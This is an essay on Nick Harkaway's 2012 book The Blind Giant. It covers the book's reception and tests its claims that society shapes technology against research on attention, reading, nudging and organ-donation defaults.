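# Nick Harkaway's The Blind Giant: technology, surveillance and human agency

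## The book, its author and its reception

*The Blind Giant: Being Human in a Digital World* (2012) is a nonfiction book by the British novelist Nick Harkaway about living with computers, phones and the internet. Harkaway argues that the effects of digital technology depend on what people and institutions choose, and that the technology itself will neither ruin people nor save them. People who take no part, he says, leave the choice to companies and states. He calls taking part "engagement", meaning a deliberate, informed share in how a society uses and governs its technology. This has little to do with the time and clicks that social media platforms count as engagement. Harkaway has published several novels since, but his entry in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, last revised in October 2025, lists no other nonfiction.

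### A novelist against the Google settlement

Nick Harkaway is the pen name of Nicholas Cornwell, who was born in Cornwall in 1972 and is a son of the spy novelist John le Carré. He studied philosophy, sociology and politics at Clare College, Cambridge, and then worked in film, according to Cheryl Morgan's (2011) *Nick Harkaway*, an interview for the online magazine Salon Futura. His first novel, *The Gone-Away World*, came out in 2008, and his second, *Angelmaker*, came out in the same year as *The Blind Giant*. He has also blogged about technology, and Hachette Australia's *The Blind Giant* page describes him as a regular contributor to FutureBook, a website of the book-trade magazine The Bookseller.

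A copyright dispute drew Harkaway into public argument about technology. Google had been digitising books without asking the rights holders. American authors and publishers sued, and in 2008 the company agreed a $125 million settlement with the Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers. Authors were included unless they opted out, which Harkaway did. In a Guardian article, *Google Books deal forces us to rethink copyright*, Harkaway (2009) called the plan for a digital library "staggering and exciting" but objected to the method. *Ursula Le Guin leads revolt against Google digital book settlement* (Alison Flood, 2010) reported that in January 2010 he joined almost 300 authors in signing a petition by Le Guin, the science fiction writer, who wanted the United States exempt from the deal. A federal judge, Denny Chin, rejected the settlement in 2011. James Gleick, who had helped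 to negotiate it for the authors, wrote that many people were gleeful that it had failed.

Harkaway explained his objection to the method in a 2012 interview with the writer Roy Christopher. He said a private company had bypassed the legislature and would have become the only body with the right to display some books. He suggested imagining BP doing the same.

In the Guardian article, Harkaway also proposed that owners renew their copyrights periodically, so that a work whose owner nobody could find would pass into the public domain. He suggested too that writers should earn something when companies mine their books for data. In *Falling down before the finish*, a copyright blogger at Duke University Libraries agreed with the first idea but rejected the second, arguing that copyright has never given an owner control over every use of a work. The blogger asked whether a scholar compiling a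 concordance to John Updike should have to pay Updike's heirs. Harkaway replied under the post that he did not insist on the new right, but wanted some income for writers in a market that favoured big companies. He thought that market "malleable". If the public ended up with sponsored novels advertising running shoes, he wrote, "it will be because we chose it." He defended the same view of technology three years later in *The Blind Giant*.

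### The quarrel of 2010 to 2012

By then a wider dispute had broken out over whether the internet was harming minds and society. Nicholas Carr, an American writer on technology, argued in *The Shallows* (2010) that internet use erodes the capacity for sustained attention. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield was warning the British public that screen time might be altering children's brains. *The best books on Impact of the Information Age*, an interview with Carr by Alec Ash, opens with a typical concern, that people may be so buried in technology that they ignore one another.

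Andrew Keen, an Anglo-American entrepreneur, criticised social networks in *Digital Vertigo* (2012). The book opens in front of the preserved body of Jeremy Bentham, which University College London keeps in a glass-fronted case. Bentham, a philosopher, designed the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates an observer could watch at any time. Keen argues that users of Facebook and Twitter have voluntarily put themselves on display, like Bentham's body. Others held that the internet would emancipate the oppressed. Watershed, the Bristol arts centre where Harkaway gave a talk in May 2012, called the two camps cyber-pessimist and cyber-utopian in its event page *Nick Harkaway* (2012), and placed him between them.

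In his afterword, Harkaway traces the book to "unpicking the idea that digital technology was responsible for all our ills", so it began as an answer to the pessimists rather than from a middle position. In May 2012 an early reader on Goodreads was delighted to see him criticise several of Carr's complaints. The finished book has a wider aim. John Murray Press's website describes it as challenging the notion that digital culture causes all modern ills and explaining where the dangers are real.

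Harkaway told Christopher that the publisher, John Murray, had asked him to write the book after the argument with Google led him to talk a good deal about digital books and then about digitisation in general.

He explained the title in the same interview. A person who saw and heard everything five or ten minutes late, he said, would keep falling over, misunderstanding conversations and breaking things. Until very recently, whole societies lived with a similar delay, of ten to fifty years, between acting and finding out what they had done. The blind giant is therefore the body politic, rather than Google or the internet. Digital technology is a possible cure for the blindness, because it lets people begin to see in real time what sort of world they are making, and perhaps change course. Harkaway added that he had noticed only after finishing the book how far he had framed it as a conflict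 between what people intend and what emerges from their unconsidered choices.

### Editions, plan and opening scenarios

John Murray released the ebook of *The Blind Giant* on 10 May 2012, according to Apple Books, and also sold a hardback in Britain. Vintage published the American edition on 15 May, according to Penguin Random House. NetGalley lists that edition only as an ebook, at $4.99. One American reader on Goodreads complained that a printed copy was hard to find, and eventually found a hardback in a New York bookshop.

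The paperback of 17 January 2013, which The Portobello Bookshop's *The Blind Giant* page lists at 304 pages, has a new subtitle, *How to Survive in the Digital Age*. Most of the book is discussion, although the new subtitle makes it sound like a manual. It ends with some suggested activities and pointers, which mention soda bread.

The fullest outline of the contents is in *The Blind Giant*, an unsigned review published on bioethics.ac.uk in March 2013. The book has three parts of three or four chapters each. The first covers the past and present: the rise of computing and the web, information overload, and how digital technology complicates law, privacy and justice. The second covers work, play, "sacred space" and crowds, which can both solve and cause problems. The third covers engagement and what being human means in a digital world. The reader's blog post *Becoming a slightly less Blind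 Giant?* (2012) names chapters six to eight as "Tahrir and London", "The Old, the Modern and the New" and "Engagement". The first title refers to the Egyptian uprising and the London riots of 2011, which were barely a year old when Harkaway wrote about them.

Harkaway told Christopher that the book was "broad by design". It covers the science of the brain, the link between copyright and privacy, and deindividuation, the supposed loss of personal restraint when people feel anonymous or absorbed in a crowd. He tried to examine how the issues connect and leave others to solve them. The book had a companion website with a forum and a post for each chapter, and the Kindle edition linked to it at the end of every chapter. Harkaway doubted that he would ever revise the text himself. He hoped it would be revised through public conversation, which would also mean "less work for me".

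Harkaway's background as a novelist shows most at the start, where he describes two possible futures. The first is a nightmare in which technology leads society and abstract thought is withering away, along with consciousness and people's sense of themselves as separate from their surroundings. The second, which he calls the "happy valley", is its attractive opposite. John Murray's description of the book draws a similar contrast between an age of isolation and disintegrating community and an age of marvels. The bioethics.ac.uk reviewer compared the scenarios to bookends. Nearly everything else in the book falls between them and concerns the present or the very near future.

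### What the reviewers made of it

The press liked the book, and praised its tone and prose more than any particular argument. Andrew McMillen, a Brisbane journalist, reviewed it together with Andrew Keen's *Digital Vertigo* in The Weekend Australian's *New portals of perception in a digital age* (2012). He found Keen's book "convoluted and messy", with whole chapters of paraphrase from academics and journalists. He called Harkaway's "measured and thoughtful". He noted that Harkaway admits his starting point only in the afterword, and described this as a "late-declared bias", but did not think it had spoiled the book. He also picked out Harkaway's comparison between switching off the internet and refusing to open the post, in which the letters still pile up and the person who ignores them doesn't know what is in them.

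Lloyd Shepherd reviewed the book for Literary Review in *Monitoring the Changes*. He began by saying that almost all books about the internet are rigid, which he thought apt for a subject that rests on binary logic. He found Harkaway different, a writer who comes to technology "not as a proselytiser but simply as a human being". In a slightly barbed compliment, he added that the book had enough aphorisms to decorate PowerPoint presentations in Shoreditch, London's start-up district, for decades.

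The Independent reviewed the paperback in four sentences. Its reviewer called Harkaway a "qualified optimist", mentioned his warnings about abuse by states and corporations, and valued the book's balance in a field where militants and diehards are loudest. John Murray quotes a line from the Guardian praising the unassuming way Harkaway uses wry personal reminiscence to say big things.

The bioethics.ac.uk reviewer was the most enthusiastic, and often recognised their own thoughts in the book. The reviewer singled out Harkaway's argument that people who can't understand the world will "make lousy decisions about it" and feel out of control, and will then attend to whatever affects them directly while neglecting larger and more distant matters. The reviewer compared Harkaway with Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, whose essay in Wired magazine had warned that new technologies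 endanger humanity more than any before them. Harkaway writes, "The hard truth is: get involved, or get sidelined," and the reviewer read him as taking the dangers seriously but drawing a more hopeful conclusion, that people should step in now.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction covers the book in one sentence, reporting Harkaway's argument that the digital revolution, for all its power to dehumanise, may save people from slavery to international corporations. This makes him sound much more hopeful about technology than he does elsewhere. John Murray's description instead emphasises that a world built for corporations and computers is likely if people fail to engage. The two accounts are compatible, since Harkaway thinks the same tools could serve either end, but the encyclopedia omits the condition that people must engage, on which the book's whole argument depends.

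### Complaints from readers

Most of the complaints about The Blind Giant come from ordinary readers, in brief comments that each reflect only one person's impression. Still, 135 of the 221 people who had rated the book on Goodreads gave it four or five stars out of five.

Several readers objected to the book's structure. One Goodreads reader, in August 2012, enjoyed the first and third parts but could not see how the second, with its street revolutions and financial crisis, related to either. Another had expected the conclusion to return to the two futures of the opening and was disappointed that it stayed in a foggy present. A third found the beginning slow, a potted history for anyone old enough to remember the birth of the web. She was also puzzled that Harkaway judges engagement on Twitter partly by how many people a user follows. He compliments somebody who follows about 15,000, and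 she asked how anyone could do that and still do anything else. She read books, saw friends, took part in two websites and avoided Facebook, and she wondered whether that made her disengaged. Her question is fair, because the number of accounts someone follows is a poor measure of the deliberate involvement Harkaway has in mind.

*Becoming a slightly less Blind Giant?* is favourable to the book, but its writer wished that Harkaway had separated fiction from nonfiction when discussing whether people read less deeply on screens than on paper. For her, the kind of book mattered more than the device. She had scribbled notes all over her hardback of *The Blind Giant* but none in her copies of his novels, one of which she had read on a Kindle. A reader on LibraryThing had a broader doubt, that Harkaway has "a little too much faith" in humanity's ability to choose well.

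Readers also remarked that the book reaches few firm conclusions, though the two who discussed this at any length took it as a deliberate invitation to reach their own. In an explanatory note at the front, Harkaway warns that much of what follows will probably be out of date by the time anyone reads it, and says he means to join the dots and offer a survey from which debate can start. The note is a good answer to readers who wanted verdicts, but a weaker one to complaints about the book's construction, because a writer who promises to join the dots has all the more reason to show how the middle of his book connects with the rest and to return to the futures with which he began.

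Harkaway's warning about the book ageing proved partly right. A Goodreads reader in February 2023 found some of the discussions "rather dated" and reckoned that a decade was about a century in computer years. Another reader, in December 2019, thought the book was well worth reading at that time because people were still asking the questions Harkaway had raised.

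## Whether society decides what a technology does

Harkaway's central argument is that an invention permits several uses, and a society's inclinations determine which of them people develop. People can change those inclinations by taking part in decisions about technology. Harkaway therefore writes that "the future is not set," in a passage that the bioethics.ac.uk reviewer quotes. He also argues that people who stay out of the decisions get sidelined.

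Harkaway gave this idea a handy name in *An Interview with Nick Harkaway* (2019), when he told the novelist Eliot Peper that he regards scientific advances as "societally plastic". That was seven years after the book, but he had already expressed the idea the year the book was published. In May 2012 he told Ash, in *The best books on Negotiating the Digital Age*, that the challenges of the time were "not technological" and depended on whether society could make the right decisions.

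### Four uses for a lens

Harkaway gave Peper the example of high-precision optics. A society that can make very accurate lenses may use the same physics for spy satellites, weather science, endoscopy (looking inside the body through a thin tube) or microbiology. Which of these it pursues, he said, depends on its biases, so the results will vary from one culture to another. A state that fears its neighbours more than disease, for example, would presumably pay for satellites before microscopes.

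The example needs some qualification, because the rich countries of the twentieth century developed all four uses. Inclination probably had more influence on how much money each use received and who controlled it than on whether it existed. Inclination was also not enough by itself, since spy satellites required rockets. Microbiology fits the claim least well. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch draper who made his own microscopes, came upon microbes in the 1670s, and no society could have been inclined towards a science of creatures nobody knew about. Harkaway is clearly right that one invention permits several uses, but his claim that society selects among them works better for uses people can already picture, such as watching an enemy from above, than for those they discover by accident.

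### Why this differs from calling technology neutral

Harkaway's view differs from the common one that technology is neutral, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Taking a hammer* (Australian Book Review, 2024), Richard King calls the common view instrumental and regrets its dominance. On this view, a person can use a hammer to drive in a nail or to kill a neighbour, and only the person's actions matter. Some readers thought Harkaway held this view. One wrote on Goodreads in 2018 that he keeps returning to the point that technology is just another tool. Harkaway rather invites this reading, since he told Christopher that digital technology is "neither specially good nor specially pernicious. It's us."

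But the optics example concerns decisions people make long before anyone uses the tool. A phone's owner chooses what to do with it after investors, engineers and governments have chosen what sort of phone to make and sell. Harkaway thinks the finished object reflects some of those choices, and his worry about phones assumes that tools aren't neutral. When he and Ash discussed John Ruskin, the Victorian critic who believed that machine-made uniformity diminished the soul, Harkaway said phones could be seen as statements of their owners' lack of individuality, because media companies sell them as an outlet for content and the owner becomes part of a corporate identity.

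The opposing view, technological determinism, is that a technology's nature largely determines its effects on society. Harkaway complained to Ash about a newspaper story of this kind, which linked behaviour on Facebook to socially aggressive narcissism. Readers had to get six paragraphs in to learn that the link was not causal. He said it was just as possible that society was narcissistic in general and that Facebook was making this visible.

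Yet Harkaway is not consistently opposed to determinism. In the same interview he repeated the economic historian David Landes's argument that the mechanical clock was the most significant invention of the last 800 years. On this argument, capitalism was impossible without the clock, because nobody can sell labour by the hour without knowing what an hour is. This fits the plasticity argument if the clock only made hourly wages possible and left societies to decide whether to adopt them. His remark to Peper that societies "are defined by the technologies that enable them" is harder to reconcile with plasticity.

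### Designs that take sides

The American political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), examined the belief that what matters is the social or economic system around a technology, not the technology itself. He found "an obvious wisdom" in this belief and thought it a good antidote to naive determinism. But people who hold it too firmly stop looking at the machines, and Winner argued that some machines favour particular political arrangements.

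One of Winner's cases is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although total tomato production rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The research helped large growers, and their success encouraged more research of the same sort, but Winner did not think anyone had plotted this.

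Harkaway could accept all of this. A society inclined towards large-scale farming got a machine for it. But a few researchers and big growers made the choice, and the 32,000 workers had no part in it.

Winner's other main example, the atom bomb, is harder for Harkaway to answer. Winner argued that a weapon so lethal requires a centralised and strictly hierarchical chain of command, whatever the politics of the country that owns it. He contrasted this with solar power, which its advocates thought more compatible with democracy and local control, though it does not require either. Most digital technology is more like solar power than the bomb, since people can run an email server in a university basement or use Google's. Even so, a social network becomes more useful to each member as others join, which favours a few very large companies whether or not anybody wants them. Society still chooses,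 but the design of a technology makes some choices much easier than others.

### Acting early or acting late

Winner also noticed that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before equipment, investment and habit fix their choices. In the same year the British scholar David Collingridge explained why that freedom is hard to use. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a sentence quoted in Edge's *What is your favorite deep, elegant, or beautiful explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge's dilemma is a serious objection to Harkaway's belief that people can redirect technology by getting involved, because they don't know what to ask for early on and may no longer be able to get it once they do.

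Harkaway's title suggests part of an answer. If digital technology cures the giant's blindness, people may notice a harm while they can still easily undo it. He also wanted some discussions to start before any harm appeared. He told Ash that researchers were already using brain scanners to extract rough images from the part of the brain that processes vision, and that people ought to discuss what the state may do with such images before the need arises. Neither suggestion fully escapes the dilemma, because a company can now gather users and investors as quickly as the public gathers evidence. Facebook was eight years old when it floated on the stock market, in the same month that *The Blind Giant* came out.

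Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to neglect his remedies. He advised societies to keep several technical options open rather than rely on one, and to prefer technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes. A system of many small units is easier to adjust than a few huge ones that need specialised and costly infrastructure. He also wanted experts to be less dogmatic. His advice amounts to asking for technology that remains easy to change. This is useful to Harkaway, who urges people to engage but says less about what they should ask for.

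The record of past regulation is also fairly encouraging. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that experience refutes the most extreme form of the dilemma. Industrial countries began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but regulation did catch up. Civil aviation and nuclear power have good safety records, according to the article, partly because a fairly small number of competent organisations run them and can build in several layers of protection. Regulators have had more trouble where a technology is diffuse and hard to define, or where its harm depends heavily on how people respond to it, and both descriptions fit most of what Harkaway writes about.

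Australia acted late in banning social media accounts for under-16s. The ban has been in force since December 2025, when Facebook was already more than twenty years old. It supports Harkaway to the extent that a parliament could still act against a strong trend, and it relies on a few large companies to keep children out, much as aviation safety relies on airlines. Whether it does any good depends on behaviour that is much harder to regulate, since a fifteen-year-old may borrow an older person's account or move to a service the law doesn't cover. Even full compliance would not by itself show that children were better off, because that depends on what they do instead. The ban also fits oddly with Harkaway's ideal of taking part, since the people it affects most are too young to vote.

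### Whether people will push

Harkaway conceded to Peper in 2019 that many things could change without violating any physical law but are intractable in practice because society "won't push against the trend". He said that earlier combinations of technology and culture had created society as it now is. If so, older technologies partly shaped the inclinations that are supposed to select new ones. This doesn't destroy the argument, since people who grew up with cars can still vote for cycle lanes, and Harkaway added that the present arrangement of society is not stable. But getting involved is harder than "get involved, or get sidelined" suggests.

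"Society" also includes people with very unequal power. Genus and Stirling criticise European Union policy for treating innovation as whatever happens to emerge from existing structures of interest and privilege. They also report the complaint that public consultation often remains marginal because institutions make the key commitments elsewhere and earlier. A person could take Harkaway's advice, attend every consultation and still be sidelined. A LibraryThing reader took from Harkaway's book that the big digital companies do unintended damage because of their size and their reliance on old financial structures. If so, even the people who run these companies have less choice than they appear to.

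The LibraryThing reader who thought that Harkaway had too much faith in people's choices gave no reasons, but Harkaway supplied some himself in 2019. He thought that democracy and capitalism depend on people being able to make "decently sensible decisions", and he asked Peper what would happen if brain science showed that they could not. He also said that fundamentalism and the attachment to Trump or Brexit were not political decisions. He thought people were protecting their sense of self as the old ties of family, place and religion weakened. These doubts count against Harkaway's hopefulness more than against the plasticity argument, which can hold even if a society chooses badly, because his hopefulness requires people to choose reasonably well and deliberately.

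The comparison with Bill Joy also raises the question of how much people can control. Joy feared that computers would become more intelligent than people, which the bioethics.ac.uk reviewer says could lead to robot rebellion, among other results. The reviewer supposed that Harkaway would happily defer to Joy on computing power, but thought Harkaway more hopeful. This makes Joy seem more fatalistic than he was. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" recommended "relinquishment", a deliberate decision not to develop the most dangerous technologies, which would itself be a social choice on a very large scale. Joy and Harkaway disagree mainly about what to choose. Joy doubted that people could safely steer certain inventions once they existed, whereas Harkaway expects that they can. Collingridge's dilemma is a problem for both, because a society that gives up a technology in advance must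 also judge it before seeing what it does.

### Peak digital and the mines

Harkaway also describes a physical limit on choice, which he calls "peak digital". McMillen quotes him defining it as a brief flowering of digital technology in which people live in "a fantasy of infinite resources at low market prices". If he is right, societies are choosing how to use digital technology based on prices that are too low, and some uses will become unaffordable when prices reflect the real costs.

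The flowering has not been especially brief. More than fourteen years after the book came out, companies are building larger data centres than ever to run AI. But the definition sets no date, so it is hard to say how long the boom would have to last before Harkaway was wrong. His point about prices is easier to defend. Physics World's *The dark heart of the lithium ion battery revolution*, a review of the book *The Elements of Power*, describes the Katanga region of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where many adults and children dig for minerals, including cobalt for batteries, with rudimentary tools and very little safety gear. About 74 million Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2020, and 43% of the country's children were malnourished. The price of a phone does not reflect the harm to these people, although their poverty also has other causes.

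According to the LibraryThing reader who wrote about the companies, Harkaway says that users of technology are complicit in the bad consequences of whatever they allow to happen, and gives the example of armed groups in Africa fighting over mines whose minerals go into virtually all mobile devices. This follows from his argument, because a society that chooses what technology does must take responsibility for the results. But the charge is less fair to individuals, since a buyer who wants a phone without those minerals has almost nothing to choose from, and one person who goes without a phone will not stop a war. Governments and manufacturers can trace minerals and refuse to buy from armed groups, and an ordinary user's responsibility is mostly to press them to do it.

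### Automation and AI

Harkaway applied the same reasoning to automation in 2019. He told Peper that automation will "kick a lot of things loose", but that the response to it will decide what comes next. Society might aim for a basic income and something close to plenty, or it might end up as a "hypercapitalist wasteland" without a social safety net. This is more determinist than his usual position, because he expects the upheaval whatever anyone wants and thinks people can choose only how to deal with it.

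Harkaway was calmer about AI when SFX magazine interviewed him in July 2023. He said AI was miraculous but also "sort of slightly terrible" at what it did. He expected its large effects to come from medical and drug research, "not the ChatGPT stuff at all", and thought biotechnology would keep surprising people for a couple of decades. His view on medicine looks sensible so far. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of a treatment for lung scarring that it had found with AI. Phase 3 trials are large, late-stage tests of whether a drug works, and the company calls this the first one for a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

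Harkaway was wrong to play down the chatbots. The successors to ChatGPT and its rivals have improved enormously, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. His own profession felt the effects earlier. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* (2025) reports a survey of 258 published novelists between February and May 2025. Just over half thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 39% said it had already reduced their income, in some cases because they had lost copywriting or translation work that supported their novels. These are the novelists' own reports and expectations, and a third of them used AI themselves, mostly to look things up, but they describe a bigger disturbance than Harkaway foresaw.

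The survey also revived the dispute that first drew Harkaway into public debate. The British government had proposed letting AI companies mine books unless authors opted out. Google's settlement would also have required authors to opt out. Of the novelists, agents and publishers surveyed, 86% wanted companies to ask permission first and pay. Responding to the findings, Tracy Chevalier, the author of *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, worried that publishers would almost inevitably turn to AI if it produced novels more cheaply. She then questioned whether this was inevitable, and said that publishers and readers could choose for reasons other than money.

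## Decision making as a skill that technology can weaken or exercise

A society can only choose what its technology does if its members can make choices. Harkaway regards this ability, which is what he means by human agency, as a skill that people lose if they stop practising it. He told Ash in May 2012 that people have to make decisions "consciously, cognitively and thoughtfully", and that democracy depends on them doing this well. He also called good decision making the core skill of the digital age. In a passage of the book that readers have posted on Goodreads' *The Blind Giant Quotes*, he writes that people are "mutable, persuadable and vulnerable to clever distortions". He compares being human to walking in a high wind, because both require constant attention.

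Judgement can fade when a machine takes over part of the work, which is the kind of loss Harkaway has in mind. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before the clinics introduced it. Other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop, and spotting a growth is a much narrower skill than choosing a government.

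### Deep reading and the ping-pong player

Carr thinks the internet damages the attention that good decisions need. In his own interview with Ash, he said that every link in a text is a small distraction, and that readers understand less of a text with links than of a plain one. He also said that people look at most web pages for ten seconds or less and glance at their email 30 or 40 times an hour, and that American teenagers sent or received well over 3,000 texts a month. (He calculated this as one every six waking minutes, but it is closer to one every nine or ten.) Carr argued that constant interruption makes people worse at thinking critically about what they read, and that heavy multitaskers seem worse at telling important information from trivia.

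Greenfield was concerned with the brain itself. Reviewing *The Shallows* for Literary Review, Greenfield called it "highly readable and timely" and lamented a survey's finding that the average American over fourteen spent only 143 minutes a week reading print.

Harkaway accepted their premise. He told Ash that people learn to play ping-pong through neuroplasticity, the brain's capacity to change with what a person repeatedly does, and he imagined that an Olympic player's brain would look slightly different from other people's. But he did not think that even a harmful change would "overtake us all at once and lock us in".

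The evidence supports him on this. Bogdan Draganski and colleagues (2004) scanned people before and after they spent three months learning to juggle. A region of the brain that handles visual motion had grown, and it shrank again after three months without practice. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to Carr's concern by asking 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use a computer. Their sustained attention improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing. This supports both Carr's claim that constant access weakens attention and Harkaway's claim that people can recover. But only about a quarter of the participants kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days, so recovering may be harder than Harkaway's example suggests.

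Greenfield's broader warnings have less support. Vaughan Bell, Dorothy Bishop and Andrew Przybylski (2015) complained in the BMJ that she had not published her claims in the scientific literature and that the research did not support them.

Carr's case about reading has held up better, though the effects are modest. Pablo Delgado and colleagues (2018) combined 54 studies and found that people understood texts slightly better on paper than on screens. The advantage appeared with informational texts but not with purely narrative ones, which supports the blogger who wished that Harkaway had discussed fiction and nonfiction separately. Lidia Altamura and colleagues (Review of Educational Research, 2025) reviewed research on reading for pleasure on screens and found that it had almost no relation to comprehension overall and a slightly negative one for younger children.

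Short videos look worse. Lan Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 71 studies with about 98,000 participants and found that heavier users had poorer attention and self-control. But most of these studies measured viewing and these abilities at the same time, so people who already struggle to concentrate may just watch more short videos.

Harkaway complained about this confusion in the Guardian's report on Facebook and narcissism, probably *Facebook's 'dark side'* (2012), which a blog reposted that March. It announced a "direct link" between narcissism and the number of friends a person had on Facebook, and said this confirmed what many sceptics had concluded. According to ScienceGuide's *Facebook’s narcissistic side*, the study's author warned that Facebook might create narcissists or might merely give them a platform. The newspaper did not quite claim a cause, but it encouraged readers to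 infer one.

The link between narcissism and the use of social networks is inconsistent. According to BPS Research Digest's *Student narcissists prefer Twitter; more mature narcissists favour Facebook* (2014), Shaun Davenport and colleagues found that narcissistic students posted no more Facebook updates than other students, but narcissistic older adults posted more than others their age. Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel (2018) pooled 57 studies and found a fairly weak correlation.

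Harkaway was a little hasty too, since he found it easy to believe that society in general was narcissistic. Eunike Wetzel and colleagues (2017) compared American students from the 1990s to the 2010s and found that narcissism had declined slightly.

### Tahrir Square and the BBC

Harkaway's other answer to Carr was that people who read in fragments may be doing something useful. He called it "synthetic reading", which means assembling one's own account from many sources instead of accepting one authority's. He gave the example of the 2011 Egyptian uprising, when someone could follow 300 or 400 people tweeting from Tahrir Square while watching the BBC or Al Jazeera, and combine what they all reported. The BBC might be wrong, he told Ash, and so might any one witness. He compared synthetic reading with the printing press, which had broken the Church's monopoly on information.

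This only partly answers Carr, because he worried about comprehension and Harkaway was talking about authority. A person may stop depending on the BBC and still find it harder to follow a long argument.

Synthetic reading works well for checking facts, though. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew (2019) watched historians, Stanford students and professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and read it closely, and well-designed sites often fooled them. The fact-checkers quickly left the site and opened new tabs to see what others said about it, and they reached better conclusions in less time. In a later study, Wineburg and colleagues (2022) found that high school students improved at this after six lessons. People can therefore practise this skill, as Harkaway would hope.

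Harkaway's reader in 2011 had two advantages, however. The first was a feed they had put together themselves. Twitter began ranking posts by algorithm in 2016, and many feeds now consist largely of posts from accounts the user never chose. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a list of the latest posts from accounts people followed. The ranked feed contained more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. But when Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, the users saw more material from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes hardly changed.

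The other advantage was that most of the witnesses were real, though even then some were not. In June 2011 "A Gay Girl in Damascus", a popular blog about the Syrian uprising, turned out to be the work of an American man studying in Edinburgh. Bloggers and journalists exposed him partly through a very good use of synthetic reading, asking whether anybody had ever met the supposed author.

Forgery has since become much easier. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers and found that people told AI-made images, video, audio and text from real ones only about 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A forger can also now invent hundreds of witnesses who agree with one another. Harkaway's method relied on 300 people making different errors, so it fails if one person is behind all 300 accounts. Synthetic reading is still worth doing, but readers now have to choose their sources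 deliberately and check that they are independent.

### Nudging and "puppeteering"

Harkaway was much more worried about nudging, or choice architecture. This means arranging options so that people tend to pick the one the arranger prefers, without forbidding the others. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized it in *Nudge* (2008), and in 2010 David Cameron's government set up a team to apply it. Harkaway told Ash that it "diminishes our ability to make decisions". If a government makes sure that voters never face a difficult decision, he said, the result looks like democracy but "is actually puppeteering".

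In the book he makes a parallel argument about companies, which use "hacks for the human mind" to get people to buy things they otherwise might not. He writes in a passage on Goodreads that the free market gets its legitimacy from informed buyers, so a company that skews their perception undermines the market. Personal data make such tricks more precise. He recommended *Predictably Irrational*, by the psychologist Dan Ariely, as self-defence, though some of its science is now in doubt. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2018) repeated one of the book's best-known experiments in many laboratories and could not confirm that recalling the Ten Commandments makes people cheat less.

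Harkaway described nudging rather unfairly. He said the alternatives to the favoured option are "awful" or "socially shameful", but Thaler and Sunstein count something as a nudge only if people can easily avoid it.

The defenders' main reply is that somebody always has to arrange the options. *'Nudge' by Richard H. Thaler and Cass R. Sunstein* (2019), a reader's notes on the book, illustrates this with a doctor describing an operation, who can say that 90 of 100 patients are alive five years later or that 10 are dead. The facts are identical, but patients may react very differently, and the doctor has to say something. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that people who present choices should do it consciously and for the chooser's benefit.

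They are right about the doctor, but a form can avoid having a default by requiring applicants to tick yes or no. Sunstein has also argued that people have limited attention, and that a good default on one matter lets them think about another. This is a stronger objection. Nobody could practise deciding everything, so Harkaway needs to say which decisions people should keep for themselves.

Both sides may also overemphasise the individual mind. Prospect's review *The Ethics of Influence by Cass R Sunstein* criticises Sunstein for blaming bad decisions on people's mental flaws and ignoring their social and economic position. The same criticism applies to Harkaway, because someone with two jobs has less time to practise making decisions.

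### What happened to organ donation

Harkaway's example was organ donation. He said that a government could "very simply" raise the donation rate by making people opt out instead of opting in, and objected only to the effect on their decision making. His assumption that the change would raise donations looked safe at the time, because Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) had reported that 12% of Germans had consented to donate under an opt-in rule, while over 99% of Austrians counted as consenting under an opt-out rule. But these figures measure consent rather than donations, and in most countries doctors still ask the family, who can refuse.

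Wales changed to an opt-out rule for organ donation in December 2015, and England followed in May 2020. In Wales, the share of possible donations that had consent from the family or the donor rose from 58% in 2015–16 to 77% in 2018–19. In England it fell from 67% in 2019 to 61% in 2023. The pandemic disrupted English hospitals and the campaign to explain the new law, so the fall does not show that the law did harm. Wales had advertised the change heavily and trained its nurses for it, so the new default may not explain all of the rise there.

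Comparisons between countries are also discouraging for opt-out rules. Adam Arshad and colleagues (2019) compared 17 countries with opt-out rules and 18 with opt-in rules. The opt-out countries had 20.3 dead donors per million people and the opt-in countries had 15.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The opt-out countries had only 4.8 living donors per million, against 15.7. In total, there were about 25 donors per million under opt-out and 31 under opt-in, although one dead donor can supply several organs. An earlier comparison of 48 countries, by Lee Shepherd and colleagues (2014), did find more dead donors under opt-out rules, but again fewer living ones. Mattea Dallacker and colleagues (2024) avoided some of the differences between countries by following five that had switched to opt-out rules, including Wales, and found no increase in donation from the dead.

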